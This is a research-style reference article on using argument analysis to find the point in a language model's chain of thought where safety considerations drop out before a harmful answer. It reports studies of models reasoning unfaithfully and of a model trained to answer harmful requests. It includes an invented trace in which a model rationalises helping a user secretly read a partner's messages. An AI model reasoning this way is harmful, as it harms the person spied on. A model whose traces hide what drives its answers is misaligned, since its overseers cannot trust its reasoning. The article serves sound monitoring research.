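# Parsing chain-of-thought traces as arguments to locate where safety considerations drop out

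## Reasoning traces, and how arguments are taken apart

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. Most leading models now write one. Their developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that end in good answers, and the models learn to write long traces with plans, calculations and double-checks.

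Because people can read a trace, it looks like a good place to watch for trouble. When a user asks for something harmful, the trace often contains a sentence about how the request could hurt somebody or break a law. In many cases the model then refuses, but in others it helps anyway, and the sentence about harm has no visible effect on what follows.

Training can make this pattern common. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained an open OpenAI model to follow a short set of written rules, including one against helping with serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems, and it learned to answer them. Before most of its seriously harmful answers, its reasoning still included a statement that the request was harmful or doubt about whether to answer it. A monitor that searched these traces for mentions of harm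 would find many, but its user still wouldn't know how the model got from the warning to the answer.

To follow that path, a reader has to know whether each sentence gives a reason, replies to one, or just fills space. Philosophers and linguists have built tools for working this out in human texts. The question is whether the same tools can locate the step at which a harm stops affecting the reasoning.

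A harm consideration is a sentence or clause in a trace that gives possible harm, illegality or a policy as a reason bearing on the answer. An unsafe completion is a final answer that a benchmark's evaluator judges to give the harmful help the user asked for. In a trace that ends in an unsafe completion, the drop-out point is the step after which no harm consideration serves as a reason for anything that leads to the answer.

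### What a trace is evidence of

To analyze a trace, researchers usually cut it into steps. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut at blank lines and measured how much each step mattered. They stopped the trace just before a step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They repeated this from just after the step. The difference between the two rates is the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning.

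In one geometry problem, the trace contained two nearly identical sentences about a possible mistake in the setup. One had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the other exposed an earlier sign error in the placement of a single point and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. Language models judging from the text alone were poor at telling such steps apart. They beat chance, but the best scored only about a ninth of what the noise in the measurements would have allowed. These were small models solving mathematics problems, and a choice between helping and refusing may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that wording alone may not show which sentence about harm affected the decision.

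A mention of harm in a chain of thought can fail to affect the answer because later sentences counter it or pass over it, which argument analysis can detect from the text. It can also fail because the text did not produce the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, and contrasts it with a shortcut straight from prompt to answer. In the standard test, experimenters plant a misleading hint in the prompt. The answer changes to match the hint, but the chain of thought hardly changes and doesn't mention it. According to the evidence reviewed in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning acknowledge such hints less than 20% of the time.

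Traces are more faithful in some models than in others. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a comparison of 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted it better than model size did. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, take a harsher view. They argue that a model can write a plausible chain because its words and steps occur together in the training data, and they cite experiments in which answers stayed the same after researchers cut the chain short or corrupted it. The range from about 40% to 90% is hard to reconcile with a single verdict on all models, but it does limit what reading a trace can establish. An argument map records the reasons given in a trace, but finding out whether those reasons affected the answer requires an experiment.

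### Schemes and critical questions

The most widely used catalogue of everyday arguments comes from the philosopher Douglas Walton and his collaborators. It consists of argument schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning, each with typical premises and a conclusion. In *Argumentation Schemes*, Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017) count more than 60, including argument from expert opinion, from analogy and from sunk costs. Nearly all are defeasible, meaning the conclusion is accepted provisionally and dropped if an exception turns up. Each scheme therefore comes with critical questions, a standard set of questions about where an argument of that kind can fail.

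Walton regarded ethical argument as a species of goal-directed practical reasoning, as *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes, so the scheme for practical reasoning is the natural one to start from. In its simplest form it runs:

- Goal premise: I have a goal G.
- Means premise: action A is a way to achieve G.
- Conclusion: so, practically speaking, I ought to do A.

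Five critical questions go with it:

1. Does G conflict with other goals of mine?
2. Would some other action also achieve G?
3. Which of these actions is the most efficient?
4. Is A practically possible for me?
5. What else would follow from doing A?

When a model helps somebody, G is usually the user's goal, which the model has taken over, and A is writing what the user asked for. The scheme fits a recipe for soup as well as it fits a recipe for poison. Neither premise has any place for harm. It comes in through the fifth question, which argumentation theorists call the side effects question, and if no sentence in the trace raises that question the argument looks complete without it. (A policy, such as a developer's rule against certain content, can also come in through the first question, as a rival goal.)

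Harm can take a stronger form, as an argument in its own right. In an argument from negative consequences, the arguer concludes that A should not happen because it would plausibly have bad results. Macagno and colleagues treat this as a counterargument that can defeat practical reasoning, if the arguer can specify the consequences and show that they are bad. Harm can also be raised as a question about the opposite argument, from positive consequences. The question list in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) includes whether bad consequences might outweigh the good ones.

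The difference between asking a question and making an argument matters for traces. "Is this okay?" only raises the question of side effects, while "This would let him follow her home" answers it. Macagno and colleagues report that asking some critical questions is enough to defeat an argument, while others must be backed by evidence, depending on who has the burden of proof. Nobody has settled where that burden lies in a model's trace. If whoever wants to help must show that helping is safe, an unanswered "Is this okay?" should stop the argument, but if the objection needs evidence, the question can go unanswered without any error in the reasoning.

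Real arguments also chain several schemes. Macagno and colleagues analyze a 2014 speech by William Hague, then British foreign secretary, about Russia's intervention in Ukraine. The speech first classifies the intervention as a violation of sovereignty, then appeals to a shared commitment against such violations, and only then reaches the consequences, although it sounds like a plain warning about them. Sentences about harm in a trace often have the same structure. "This is stalking" is a classification, and the argument about bad consequences depends on it. Disputing the word "stalking" can therefore remove the harm from a trace without addressing the consequences.

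### Toulmin's six roles

Walton sorted arguments into kinds, while the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin described in 1958 six roles that the parts of an argument play. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a city debating protected bike lanes. The claim is that the city should build them. The data, which the paper calls grounds, are that streets with such lanes have fewer injured cyclists. The warrant is the rule that makes the data relevant to the claim, here that safer infrastructure lowers the risk of a crash. Backing, such as safety studies, supports the warrant. A qualifier limits the claim ("especially on busy urban corridors"). A rebuttal states when the claim would fail, as it might if removing a traffic lane delayed ambulances.

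Toulmin's scheme is hard to apply in practice. People seldom state their warrants, and critics such as James Freeman have found it hard to distinguish data, warrant and backing in ordinary text. *Argumentation models and their use in corpus annotation* (Lopes Cardoso, Sousa-Silva and colleagues, 2023), a survey, reports that Habernal and Gurevych abandoned warrants and qualifiers when they annotated 340 documents about education with Toulmin's roles.

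Freeman's own repair is useful for traces. He borrowed the distinction between rebutting defeaters, which give evidence that the conclusion is false, and undercutting defeaters, which attack the step from premises to conclusion. He then added counters to defeaters, which answer an objection and so support the conclusion indirectly. Toulmin's six roles don't include such a reply, though it is often what removes a harm from a trace.

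### Discourse relations

Rhetorical Structure Theory, which the linguists William Mann and Sandra Thompson set out in the 1980s, explains how the parts of any text fit together, whether or not the text is an argument. Its smallest unit is roughly a clause. Most relations join two stretches of text of unequal weight, a nucleus and a satellite. *Neural Generative Rhetorical Structure Parsing* (2019) gives the test for telling them apart, which is that the text still makes sense without the satellite but not without the nucleus. Joined units combine into larger ones until a single tree covers the whole text. Mann and Thompson's original list had 23 relations, according to *Beyond The Wall Street Journal* (2019), and later lists vary.

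One relation on the list is evidence. In an example from *Discourse-Aware Text Simplification* (2023), a writer's good experience with an income tax program (the satellite) gives the reader reason to believe the program works (the nucleus). For harm, the relation to watch is concession, as in "It's dangerous, but here is how." The *Chinese Discourse Annotation Reference Manual* (2022) defines concession as the case where the writer admits the satellite but still claims the nucleus.

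Discourse relations do not correspond exactly to support and attack. *End-to-End Argument Mining over Varying Rhetorical Structures* (2024) shows, for instance, that one half of a restatement can support the other. An analyst who wants to extract reasons and objections from a discourse tree must still decide which relations count as support and which as attack. ReasoningFlow, a later system for traces, avoids part of this difficulty by using its own labels for steps and links.

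### One trace, marked up

Take an invented case. A user asks how to read their partner's private messages without the partner finding out. Before it answers, the model writes:

1. The user wants to read their partner's messages without the partner finding out.
2. That would invade the partner's privacy, and it may well be illegal.
3. Then again, couples often share their phones, so the partner probably wouldn't mind.
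4. Knowing what is going on would also put the user's mind at rest.
5. So I should explain how to do it.
6. Privacy does matter, though, so I'll finish with a reminder about trust.

The final answer then gives the instructions, with the reminder at the end. All three kinds of analysis apply to the trace:

| Sentence | Argument scheme | Toulmin's role | Discourse relation | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
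| 1 | Practical reasoning: the goal | Data | Circumstance, satellite of 5 | Supports 5 |
| 2 | Negative consequences | Rebuttal | Antithesis, satellite of 3 | Attacks 5 |
| 3 | Popular practice | No slot (a reply to the rebuttal) | Nucleus to 2 | Attacks 2 |
| 4 | Positive consequences | Data | Justify, satellite of 5 | Supports 5 |
| 5 | Practical reasoning: the conclusion | Claim | Nucleus of the whole | Leads to the answer |
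| 6 | None | Resembles a qualifier | Concession, satellite of 5 | No link into 5 |

The table has no warrant because the trace doesn't include one. The warrant would be something like "an assistant should do what gets users what they want", and writing it out makes the argument look weaker.

Sentence 2 is a proper objection to explaining how to do it, because it names the consequences and calls them an invasion of privacy. Sentence 3 answers the objection by disputing a premise. Reading someone's messages invades their privacy only if they have not agreed to it, and the guess about shared phones supplies the agreement. In Freeman's terms, this is a counter to a defeater. The guess rests on what couples often do, and the opening sentence of the trace is evidence against it, since a user whose partner wouldn't mind has no need for secrecy. No later sentence checks the guess. It is qualified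 with "probably" when it first appears, but the conclusion that depends on it has no qualifier.

The drop-out point is sentence 3. Through that sentence, the partner's privacy is still a reason in the argument, if only as something to reply to. Sentences 4 and 5 would read the same if nobody had mentioned it. Privacy returns in sentence 6 and shapes the wording of the final answer, but the decision to help has already been made, in either sentence 4 or sentence 5, depending on how the analyst counts. The reminder depends on that decision and does not support it. This is why the definition refers to reasons for what leads to the answer. A test that checked only whether considering harm had some effect on the reply would count this trace as a success.

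### Four ways for a harm to drop out

Small edits to the same trace produce four different failures. This reference introduces both this four-way division and the idea of a drop-out point, though published labels overlap with parts of the division.

A trace may never mention a harm. Without sentences 2, 3 and 6, what remains is a tidy piece of practical reasoning that leaves out the question of side effects. Such a trace contains no harm consideration to lose, so structural analysis cannot find a point where one drops out.

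A trace may mention a harm but leave it unconnected to the answer. If we cut only sentences 3 and 6, the warning about privacy counts against the conclusion and nothing rebuts it. As the argument is written, this objection should defeat the conclusion, but the trace reaches the conclusion anyway. The point where the safety consideration drops out moves up to sentence 2.

In the trace as first written, the reply to the harm is an assumption. Two published labels nearly fit this case. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels charitable readings of the user's intent that serve as permission to proceed, and *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) marks sentences in which a model recognises a harm and rationalises helping anyway. But a legitimate reply can have exactly the same structure. If the user had mentioned that the partner had agreed, sentence 3 could have cited that fact, and the attack on sentence 2 would have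 been fair. To tell the two apart, an annotator has to check whether the premise came from the request.

Last, a harm may appear only as a disclaimer. Without sentences 2 and 3, privacy first appears in sentence 6, after the decision to help. Khursheed and colleagues separately label a worse variant, in which the disclaimer serves as the reason the model may answer. "I can explain this as long as I add a warning" turns the harm consideration into support for helping. An annotator who marked only the presence of a warning would miss this reversal.

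### Agreement and prediction scores

All of these labels are judgements, and careful readers will sometimes disagree. For instance, the table treats sentence 2 as part of an antithesis, in which a writer sets two incompatible things against each other and sides with one of them, but some readers would call it the satellite of a concession. Anyone building on such labels first needs to know how often independent annotators choose the same ones.

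Raw agreement is a poor guide when one label dominates. Imagine two annotators who mark each sentence of a trace as a harm consideration or not, and who each choose "not" about 92% of the time. Even if they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on roughly 85% of sentences. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

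If the two annotators agree on 90% of the sentences, kappa is (0.90 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85), or 0.33. Their agreement exceeds the 85% expected by chance by 5 percentage points, out of a possible 15. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance; by a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.6 is substantial. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement, and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It also handles more than two annotators, missing labels, and ordered labels.

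Detailed label sets tend to lower these figures. According to Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, a richer annotation model captures more of an argument but requires more expert annotators and makes high agreement less likely, so many projects settle for a shallow scheme. An analyst who wants to separate an unsupported assumption from a fair reply needs a richer one.

Other scores measure how well a program predicts labels or outcomes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the program's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives it finds). Macro F1 averages F1 over all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect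 ranking gives 1.

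## Tools for finding argument schemes in human debate

Real text is harder to mark up than a six-sentence example written for the purpose. Most of the evidence on how much harder comes from people arguing on television and debate websites. Researchers have used this material to test whether trained annotators choose the same scheme for the same argument, and whether a program can learn to make the same choices.

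### Question Time

*Mining Complex Patterns of Argumentative Reasoning in Natural Language Dialogue* (Ruiz-Dolz, Kikteva and Lawrence, 2025) presents QT-SCHEMES, a corpus built from five 2021 episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which politicians and other guests debate questions from an audience. An earlier project had already cut the transcripts into short statements and linked premises to conclusions, so Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues only had to name the pattern behind each link, using 24 of Walton's schemes.

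Two of the authors labelled the arguments using Walton's definitions. They found a scheme for 441 of the 891 arguments, so about half fitted none of the 24 schemes. Although both were specialists, their kappa was 0.39 on the 12% of the data used to check agreement, well short of substantial agreement.

One of their examples shows why the task is hard. A speaker says that "we" must "embed the successes" so far, and concludes that there is still work to do. The annotators labelled this an argument from waste, whose premises are that past efforts will be lost if we stop now and that this would be bad. The speaker states neither premise, so the annotators had to infer the first from "embed" and the second from "successes".

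A few hundred labelled arguments are too few to train a program on, so Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues first trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model from 2019, on 1,893 textbook-style arguments that language models had written to fit 20 of the schemes. They tested it on one episode of the programme, containing 100 labelled arguments, and its macro F1 was 1 out of 100. Breaking the textbook arguments into fragments, to imitate how speakers leave things out, raised the score to 3, and further training on the other four episodes raised it to 9. The much larger Llama 3.3 scored 29 with textbook examples in its prompt, but only 22 with examples from the programme.

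Scores rose sharply when the researchers merged the schemes into eight families. RoBERTa then reached 62, and the best Llama score was 35. But the merger removes the distinction that matters most for finding considerations of harm, because the practical reasoning family includes both practical reasoning itself and argument from consequences. Even a perfect family classifier would give the same label to a reason for helping ("the user wants this, so I should write it") and a reason against it ("this would hurt somebody, so I shouldn't").

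Testing on QT-SCHEMES also doesn't show how well these programs detect arguments from consequences, because all 34 of its examples are in the training episodes. A program could therefore score well on the test episode without recognising any warning about bad results. The textbook corpus contains no arguments from consequences and no practical reasoning.

The researchers also asked the language models to explain their labels. Some explanations of correct labels seemed sensible at first but quoted the wrong part of the argument or described the scheme so generally that the description would fit almost anything. An analyst who uses a model to label traces should therefore check which sentence it cites as evidence, even when the label is right.

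### The Argument Scheme Key

It is hard for an annotator to choose among dozens of schemes at once. *Annotating Argument Schemes* (Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020) splits the choice into a decision tree of yes-or-no questions. Two trained annotators used the tree to sort the 505 arguments in the first 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump among 60 schemes, and they placed all but 14. On the roughly 50 arguments that both annotators labelled, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.72.

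They then turned the tree into the Argument Scheme Key, modelled on the keys that biologists use to identify species. Each entry offers two descriptions, and the annotator's choice leads either to another entry or to the name of a scheme. The kappa of 0.72 was measured on the earlier tree, so it is only indirect evidence about the key.

Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *EthiX*, give a worked path for an argument about abortion: legal access to it improves the health and safety of pregnant people. The argument has no stated conclusion, so they first add one, that pregnant people should have the right to choose abortion. Then they answer six questions:

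1. Does the argument rely on a source's opinion or character? No.
2. Is the conclusion about a course of action? Yes.
3. Does the argument focus on the outcome of that action? Yes.
4. Does the conclusion promote a positive outcome? Yes.
5. Does the action assist someone else? No.
6. Does the action promote a goal? Yes.

The result is argument from positive consequences.

The same questions are harder to answer for the invented trace about a partner's messages. Its second sentence was "That would invade the partner's privacy, and it may well be illegal." An annotator would first have to add a conclusion, such as "so I shouldn't explain how to do it", after which the first two questions are easy. The third is hard because the sentence makes two kinds of objection. An invasion of privacy is an outcome of the action, while illegality depends on what a rule forbids. The key requires a single answer,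 so the annotator must either split the sentence or drop one of the objections.

The fifth question causes a different problem. When an assistant gives a reason for complying with a request, the action nearly always helps someone else. Walton's scheme for this is argument from need for help, but Visser and colleagues' annotators used it only twice in the debate. A pattern that is rare in presidential debates could be among the most common in a trace, and a program trained on debates would have had almost no examples of it.

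Even with the tree, the annotators disagreed about some cases. In one, Clinton said she would pay for her proposals by taxing the wealthy, because it was time they paid their fair share. One annotator classified this as practical reasoning, which promotes a goal, and the other as an argument from values. Annotators could also disagree about "It would violate her privacy", because privacy is a value and losing it is a consequence.

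### Language models and the key

In *Multi-Class versus Means-End*, Heinrich, Al-Khatib and Stein (2025) tested whether questions that may help people could also help a language model, using a version of the key cut to three questions and four schemes. If the conclusion is about a course of action, the scheme is argument from consequences. If it isn't, and the argument explicitly mentions values, the scheme is argument from values. The last question, about causes, distinguishes between argument from cause to effect and argument from example.

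They prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with the questions and trained a separate copy of BERT, an older and smaller model, to answer each one. For comparison, both kinds of model also chose directly from the list of four schemes. The test arguments came from EthiX and the Clinton–Trump debate.

| Method | EthiX, macro F1 | Clinton–Trump debate, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, choosing from the list | 0.63 | 0.44 |
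| GPT-4o-mini, following the key | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| BERT, choosing from the list | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| BERT, following the key | 0.68 | 0.38 |

The key made every score worse, but it shows where errors occur. For arguments from consequences in EthiX, GPT-4o-mini usually failed at the first question, identifying the conclusion as being about a course of action in only 3 of 10 cases. When it chose from the list instead, it labelled all 10 correctly, but it also wrongly gave that label to several other arguments.

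A likely reason is that the first question concerns the conclusion, which people often leave out. "This would cause suffering" doesn't mention a course of action until a reader adds "so we shouldn't do it". The EthiX annotators could fill such gaps using Kialo's map of the debate, which the model didn't have. The exact scores mean little with only 10 test arguments per scheme from each source, but the drop from 10 to 3 is large enough to take seriously. Anyone using a model to apply the key to a trace should probably have it write out the missing conclusion first.

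### Ethical debates

EthiX is the scheme corpus whose subject matter is closest to harm. Its 686 arguments come from Kialo, a website where users build a tree of reasons for and against a claim. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues chose 22 debates on ethical questions, such as whether to legalise all drugs or abolish the death penalty. Using the key, they found 45 of Walton's schemes, nearly half of which appeared fewer than ten times. They kept the eight most common, including argument from negative consequences, which has 78 examples.

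A second annotator labelled three of the debates, about 13% of the arguments, and kappa was 0.52. This is between the 0.39 for QT-SCHEMES, whose annotators worked from definitions alone, and the 0.72 for the presidential debate. The ranking is consistent with guided questions helping, but the three projects also differed in their speakers, annotators and sets of schemes, and nobody has compared the methods on the same arguments.

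Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also trained six small language models on EthiX. The best, ERNIE, reached a macro F1 of 0.63 on debates it had partly seen in training. When they held out a whole debate, its average fell to 0.52. ERNIE had evidently learned partly from the topics, so a model trained on debates about euthanasia and cannabis may be less accurate at labelling traces about malware.

The same team went on to test seven language models without any special training. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?*, varied the prompt in several ways. Some prompts gave only the names of the schemes, and some added an instruction to think step by step. Others included two examples of each scheme, with or without definitions or short descriptions that ChatGPT had written. These are the macro F1 scores on EthiX:

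| Model | Names only | Names, step by step | Examples | Examples and definitions | Examples and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Mistral | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Gemini-1.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Grok-2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
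| Claude-3.5 Sonnet | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The small models, Llama-3.2 and Mistral, scored far below the rest. Examples helped every model, but step-by-step reasoning did little for most of them and lowered Claude's score. Adding the steps of the Argument Scheme Key to the prompt brought no meaningful gain.

All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would very likely do better. But the labels limit how accurately any model can be scored, because two careful annotators agree only moderately on the right answer. A model's answer that differs from the official label may match the other annotator's.

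On four schemes that EthiX shares with the textbook-style corpus, GPT-4o with examples scored 0.67 on arguments written by Kialo users and a perfect 1.00 on arguments written by language models. The generated arguments often contain the wording of the scheme itself, such as "is an expert in". The same gap ruined RoBERTa's scores on *Question Time*. Chain-of-thought traces are also written by models, but the models weren't asked to fit a scheme, so we can't use the perfect score to predict how well a classifier would do on traces.

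The 2025 evaluation merged positive and negative consequences into a single class, which limits its use for identifying considerations of harm. In the invented trace, the invasion of the partner's privacy and the user's peace of mind would both count as arguments from consequences, though the first is a reason to refuse and the second a reason to help. Claude's score of 0.65 therefore doesn't measure how often it can distinguish negative consequences from positive ones.

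### Tools for each step

Before naming an argument scheme, a person or program must divide the text into units, pick out the ones that belong to an argument, and connect them.

The best-developed software for marking up text by hand comes from the University of Dundee. OVA is a browser-based tool for drawing argument maps, and AIFdb is an online database that stores these maps, including the Clinton–Trump corpus, in a common format. *An Online Annotation Assistant for Argument Schemes* (Lawrence, Visser and Reed, 2019) adds the Argument Scheme Key to OVA, so annotators can answer its questions while drawing a map. OVA was still in use in 2025, when Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues directed readers to its third version to view arguments from QT-SCHEMES.

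Language models can do some of the segmentation. In *I'd Like to Have an Argument, Please*, de Wynter and Yuan (2023) asked GPT-4 to mark where each argument began and ended in reviews of scientific papers and the authors' replies. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 71 when it gave line numbers for numbered text, and 65 when it copied out the text. A model trained for the task scored 72. Numbering the sentences of a trace before asking a model to analyze it is easy and seems to help.

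De Wynter and Yuan's second task is the closest in this literature to searching for a drop-out point. GPT-4 had to match each criticism in a review to the passage in the reply that answered it, much as an analyst must match a harm to the sentence that deals with it. It scored 54, against 40 for the best specialised model, but only 10 when asked to give the same matches as a grid of ones and zeros, which is worse than random guessing. De Wynter and Yuan conclude that GPT-4 was not really reasoning about the arguments. Whether or not they are right, a change of output format can ruin a set of annotations, so the format needs testing before anyone relies on them.

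Detecting premises and claims is the oldest task in the field, and high scores on it can be misleading. A 2025 paper by Feger, Boland and Dietze is subtitled "State-Of-The-Art Models Learn Datasets, Not Arguments". In Touché's shared task *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026*, which lists the paper as related work, teams compete with detectors that are tested on data the organisers hold back. Chain-of-thought traces differ more from the detectors' training data than most of these test sets do, so a detector's published score is best treated as an upper limit.

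The relations between sentences matter most for following a harm through a trace, but labeled examples of attacks are scarce. Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*, list seven corpora with marked relations. One of these, the full *Question Time* corpus, covers 30 episodes and has 7,501 links of support but only 737 of conflict. They used the seven corpora to build 112,212 multiple-choice questions of sixteen kinds, all of which ask for a missing premise or conclusion in a structure of support. None tests whether a model can identify which sentence attacks which, so a model could answer every question correctly and still miss the reply that removes a harm from the reasoning.

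Even human annotators don't consistently agree on what counts as support or attack. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues cite Krippendorff's alpha values ranging from 0.43 for television debates to 0.81 for persuasive essays. Nobody knows yet where chain-of-thought traces would fall in that range. They are better organised than live speech but digress more than essays.

Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues have released a downloadable scheme classifier, the RoBERTa model that scored 62 on the eight families. It is useful for separating, for example, appeals to experts from appeals to consequences. *R-Debater* (2025), a system that generates debate speeches, instead prompts a general model to list every scheme it finds in a speaker's turn, with a reason of up to 40 words that cites the text. Allowing several labels suits traces better than forcing a single choice, because a sentence like the one about privacy and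 illegality can keep both of its objections.

A much simpler label may be more reliable than any argument scheme. The argumentation theorist Jean Wagemans sorts statements into facts, values and policies as part of a rival to Walton's catalogue. In *Beyond Recognising Entailment* (Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan, 2024), annotators applied his system to Kialo arguments using ArgNotator, a tool built for the task. Their agreement on the three-way label was about 0.75 on a measure similar to kappa, and a trained RoBERTa model reached an F1 of 81. Agreement fell to 0.25 on the final type of argument, which combines several such judgements. In a trace, a step from facts and values to a policy ("so I should explain how to do it") marks the move from reasons to a decision. A program that finds policy statements could help locate this move without naming any scheme.

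Before the main task in their study, each trainee annotator had to reach a kappa of 0.75 with the expert on a set of ten arguments. Agreement still drifted afterwards, and the researchers discarded all of one annotator's labels. A project that labels long traces over several weeks would need to keep checking agreement.

Discourse parsers, which automatically build the trees of Rhetorical Structure Theory, are the least direct way to find schemes. Visser and colleagues report that Cabrio and colleagues looked for correspondences between five of Walton's schemes and the relations in the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with marked discourse links. Argument from consequences was not among the five. Another drawback for traces is that the trees join neighbouring stretches of text. If a model raises a harm in its third sentence and addresses it in its fortieth, a tree can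 connect the two only through all the text in between.

*ArgBench* (2026) combines 33 existing datasets into one benchmark and tests five families of language models on 46 tasks, from finding arguments to judging and generating them. The field's annual workshop, ArgMining, has turned towards machine reasoning. Its 2026 announcement, *The 13th Workshop on Argument Mining and Reasoning Co-located with ACL 2026*, lists arguments in both human and machine reasoning as the special focus.

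The workshop's competition that year still used human documents, in this case UN and UNESCO resolutions. Each team had to classify paragraphs, choose among 141 tags and draw directed relations, using only open-weight models of modest size. *LLM-INSTRUCT at UZH Shared Task 2026* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which retrieves a shortlist of plausible tags and then has a model choose among them. The same method could make a catalogue of 60 schemes manageable without merging the schemes into families.

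### What goes wrong on a trace

All this software assumes text in which people try to persuade other people. A trace breaks that assumption in at least three ways.

The first problem is that arguments often leave parts unstated. In EthiX, 52% of the arguments have no stated conclusion, but the 2025 evaluation found that this made little difference. Claude's best score was 0.62 on arguments with missing parts and 0.65 on the whole set. The prompt included the question under debate, so a model could work out what each argument was for or against. A trace about a risky request also has such a question, whether to help, and an analyst can include it in the prompt.

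Missing premises, such as the unstated step from sharing a phone to agreeing to have one's messages read, are harder. The EthiX result is little reassurance here, because the gaps in EthiX are mostly missing conclusions. A correct label also doesn't show whether the argument is good. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which applies Walton's schemes to social media, points out that a fallacy can fit the same scheme as a sound argument, and that it persuades people because it resembles one. A classifier that labels the sentence about phones as popular practice would be correct, but its user would still have to notice that the practice is irrelevant.

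The second problem is self-correction. A trace may contain "This could get someone hurt. Wait, the user said it's for a novel." The *Question Time* classifiers take one argument at a time, as a premise and a conclusion, so they would label the warning the same way whether the model went on to rely on it or withdrew it. A tool for finding drop-out points has to distinguish these two cases.

Withdrawing a concern is not a fault in itself. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* cites Walton's view that revising a position in light of new considerations is a legitimate part of ethical argument.

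Repetition causes the opposite error. Visser and colleagues describe a passage in which Trump appears to give several reasons for a claim about immigration, but most of them are the same statement in other words. A trace that mentions a danger four times may likewise contain only one objection, and counting mentions would make it look more cautious than it is.

Third, a trace has only one speaker. In a debate transcript, every statement is labelled with a speaker's name, and on Kialo every reason is listed as "pro" or "con" under the claim it addresses. De Wynter and Yuan's model received the criticism in one document and the reply in another. In each case, a program can use the labels or layout to infer which side a statement is likely to be on. In a trace, the same speaker raises the harm, plays it down and makes the decision, sometimes in one sentence. Annotators could restore part of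 the missing information by marking each sentence as leaning towards helping or refusing before they look for a scheme. This would also keep positive and negative consequences separate.

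## Argument schemes in the moral reasoning of nine models

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, a September 2026 study by Daan Henselmans, Derck Prinzhorn and Arno Libert of the Aithos Research Foundation in Amsterdam, uses Walton's critical questions to test the arguments of language models. Annotators labelling a television debate can't ask the speakers to defend what they meant, but researchers can question a model straight away. The researchers gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas from the most ambiguous part of the MoralChoice benchmark. They removed the two options supplied with each dilemma, so the models had to write their own verdicts. Such dilemmas have no answer key, so the researchers graded how well each model could defend its verdict.

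### Four phases

First, the researchers collected the reasoning that came before each verdict and the justification in the visible answer. Seven of the models have a separate channel for reasoning. Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 do not, so the researchers prompted them to write out their reasoning before answering.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, then read the reasoning and the justification separately and named the most prominent scheme in each. It chose from 13 of Walton's schemes that the researchers considered relevant to moral deliberation, and could fall back on about 45 others. It also rewrote the critical questions of the chosen scheme to fit the dilemma.

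In an invented example, a model decides that a doctor should break confidentiality to warn a patient's wife about his infection. The model's argument might fit the scheme of value-based practical reasoning, which adds a value, such as protecting life, to the goal and means of ordinary practical reasoning. The standard question about side effects could become "Would other patients stop telling the doctor about their infections?"

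In the third phase the model answered these questions. In the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each graded the answers on three criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier:

- Acceptability: is it reasonable to believe the claims?
- Relevance: do they bear on the conclusion?
- Grounds, or sufficiency: do they together give enough reason to accept it?

"Some patients might say less, but that is a small cost" is believable and relevant but weak on grounds, because it gives no reason to think the cost is small. The judges marked each criterion as not met, partly met or fully met, which the researchers converted to 0, 0.5 and 1. The judges then graded the whole exchange on the same three criteria. A separate mark for whether the model held its position didn't count towards failure, because Walton allows an arguer to change position for a good reason.

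### Where the defences failed

The two judges produced 6,778 gradings. The researchers counted a grading as a failure if it had the lowest mark on any criterion, and 18.2% did.

| Model | Reasoning available | Average score | Failure rate | Dilemmas where the scheme differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None (encrypted) | 0.89 | 1.0% | Unknown |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Full | 0.80 | 3.3% | 21.0% |
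| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Full | 0.79 | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | Full | 0.80 | 7.5% | 21.5% |
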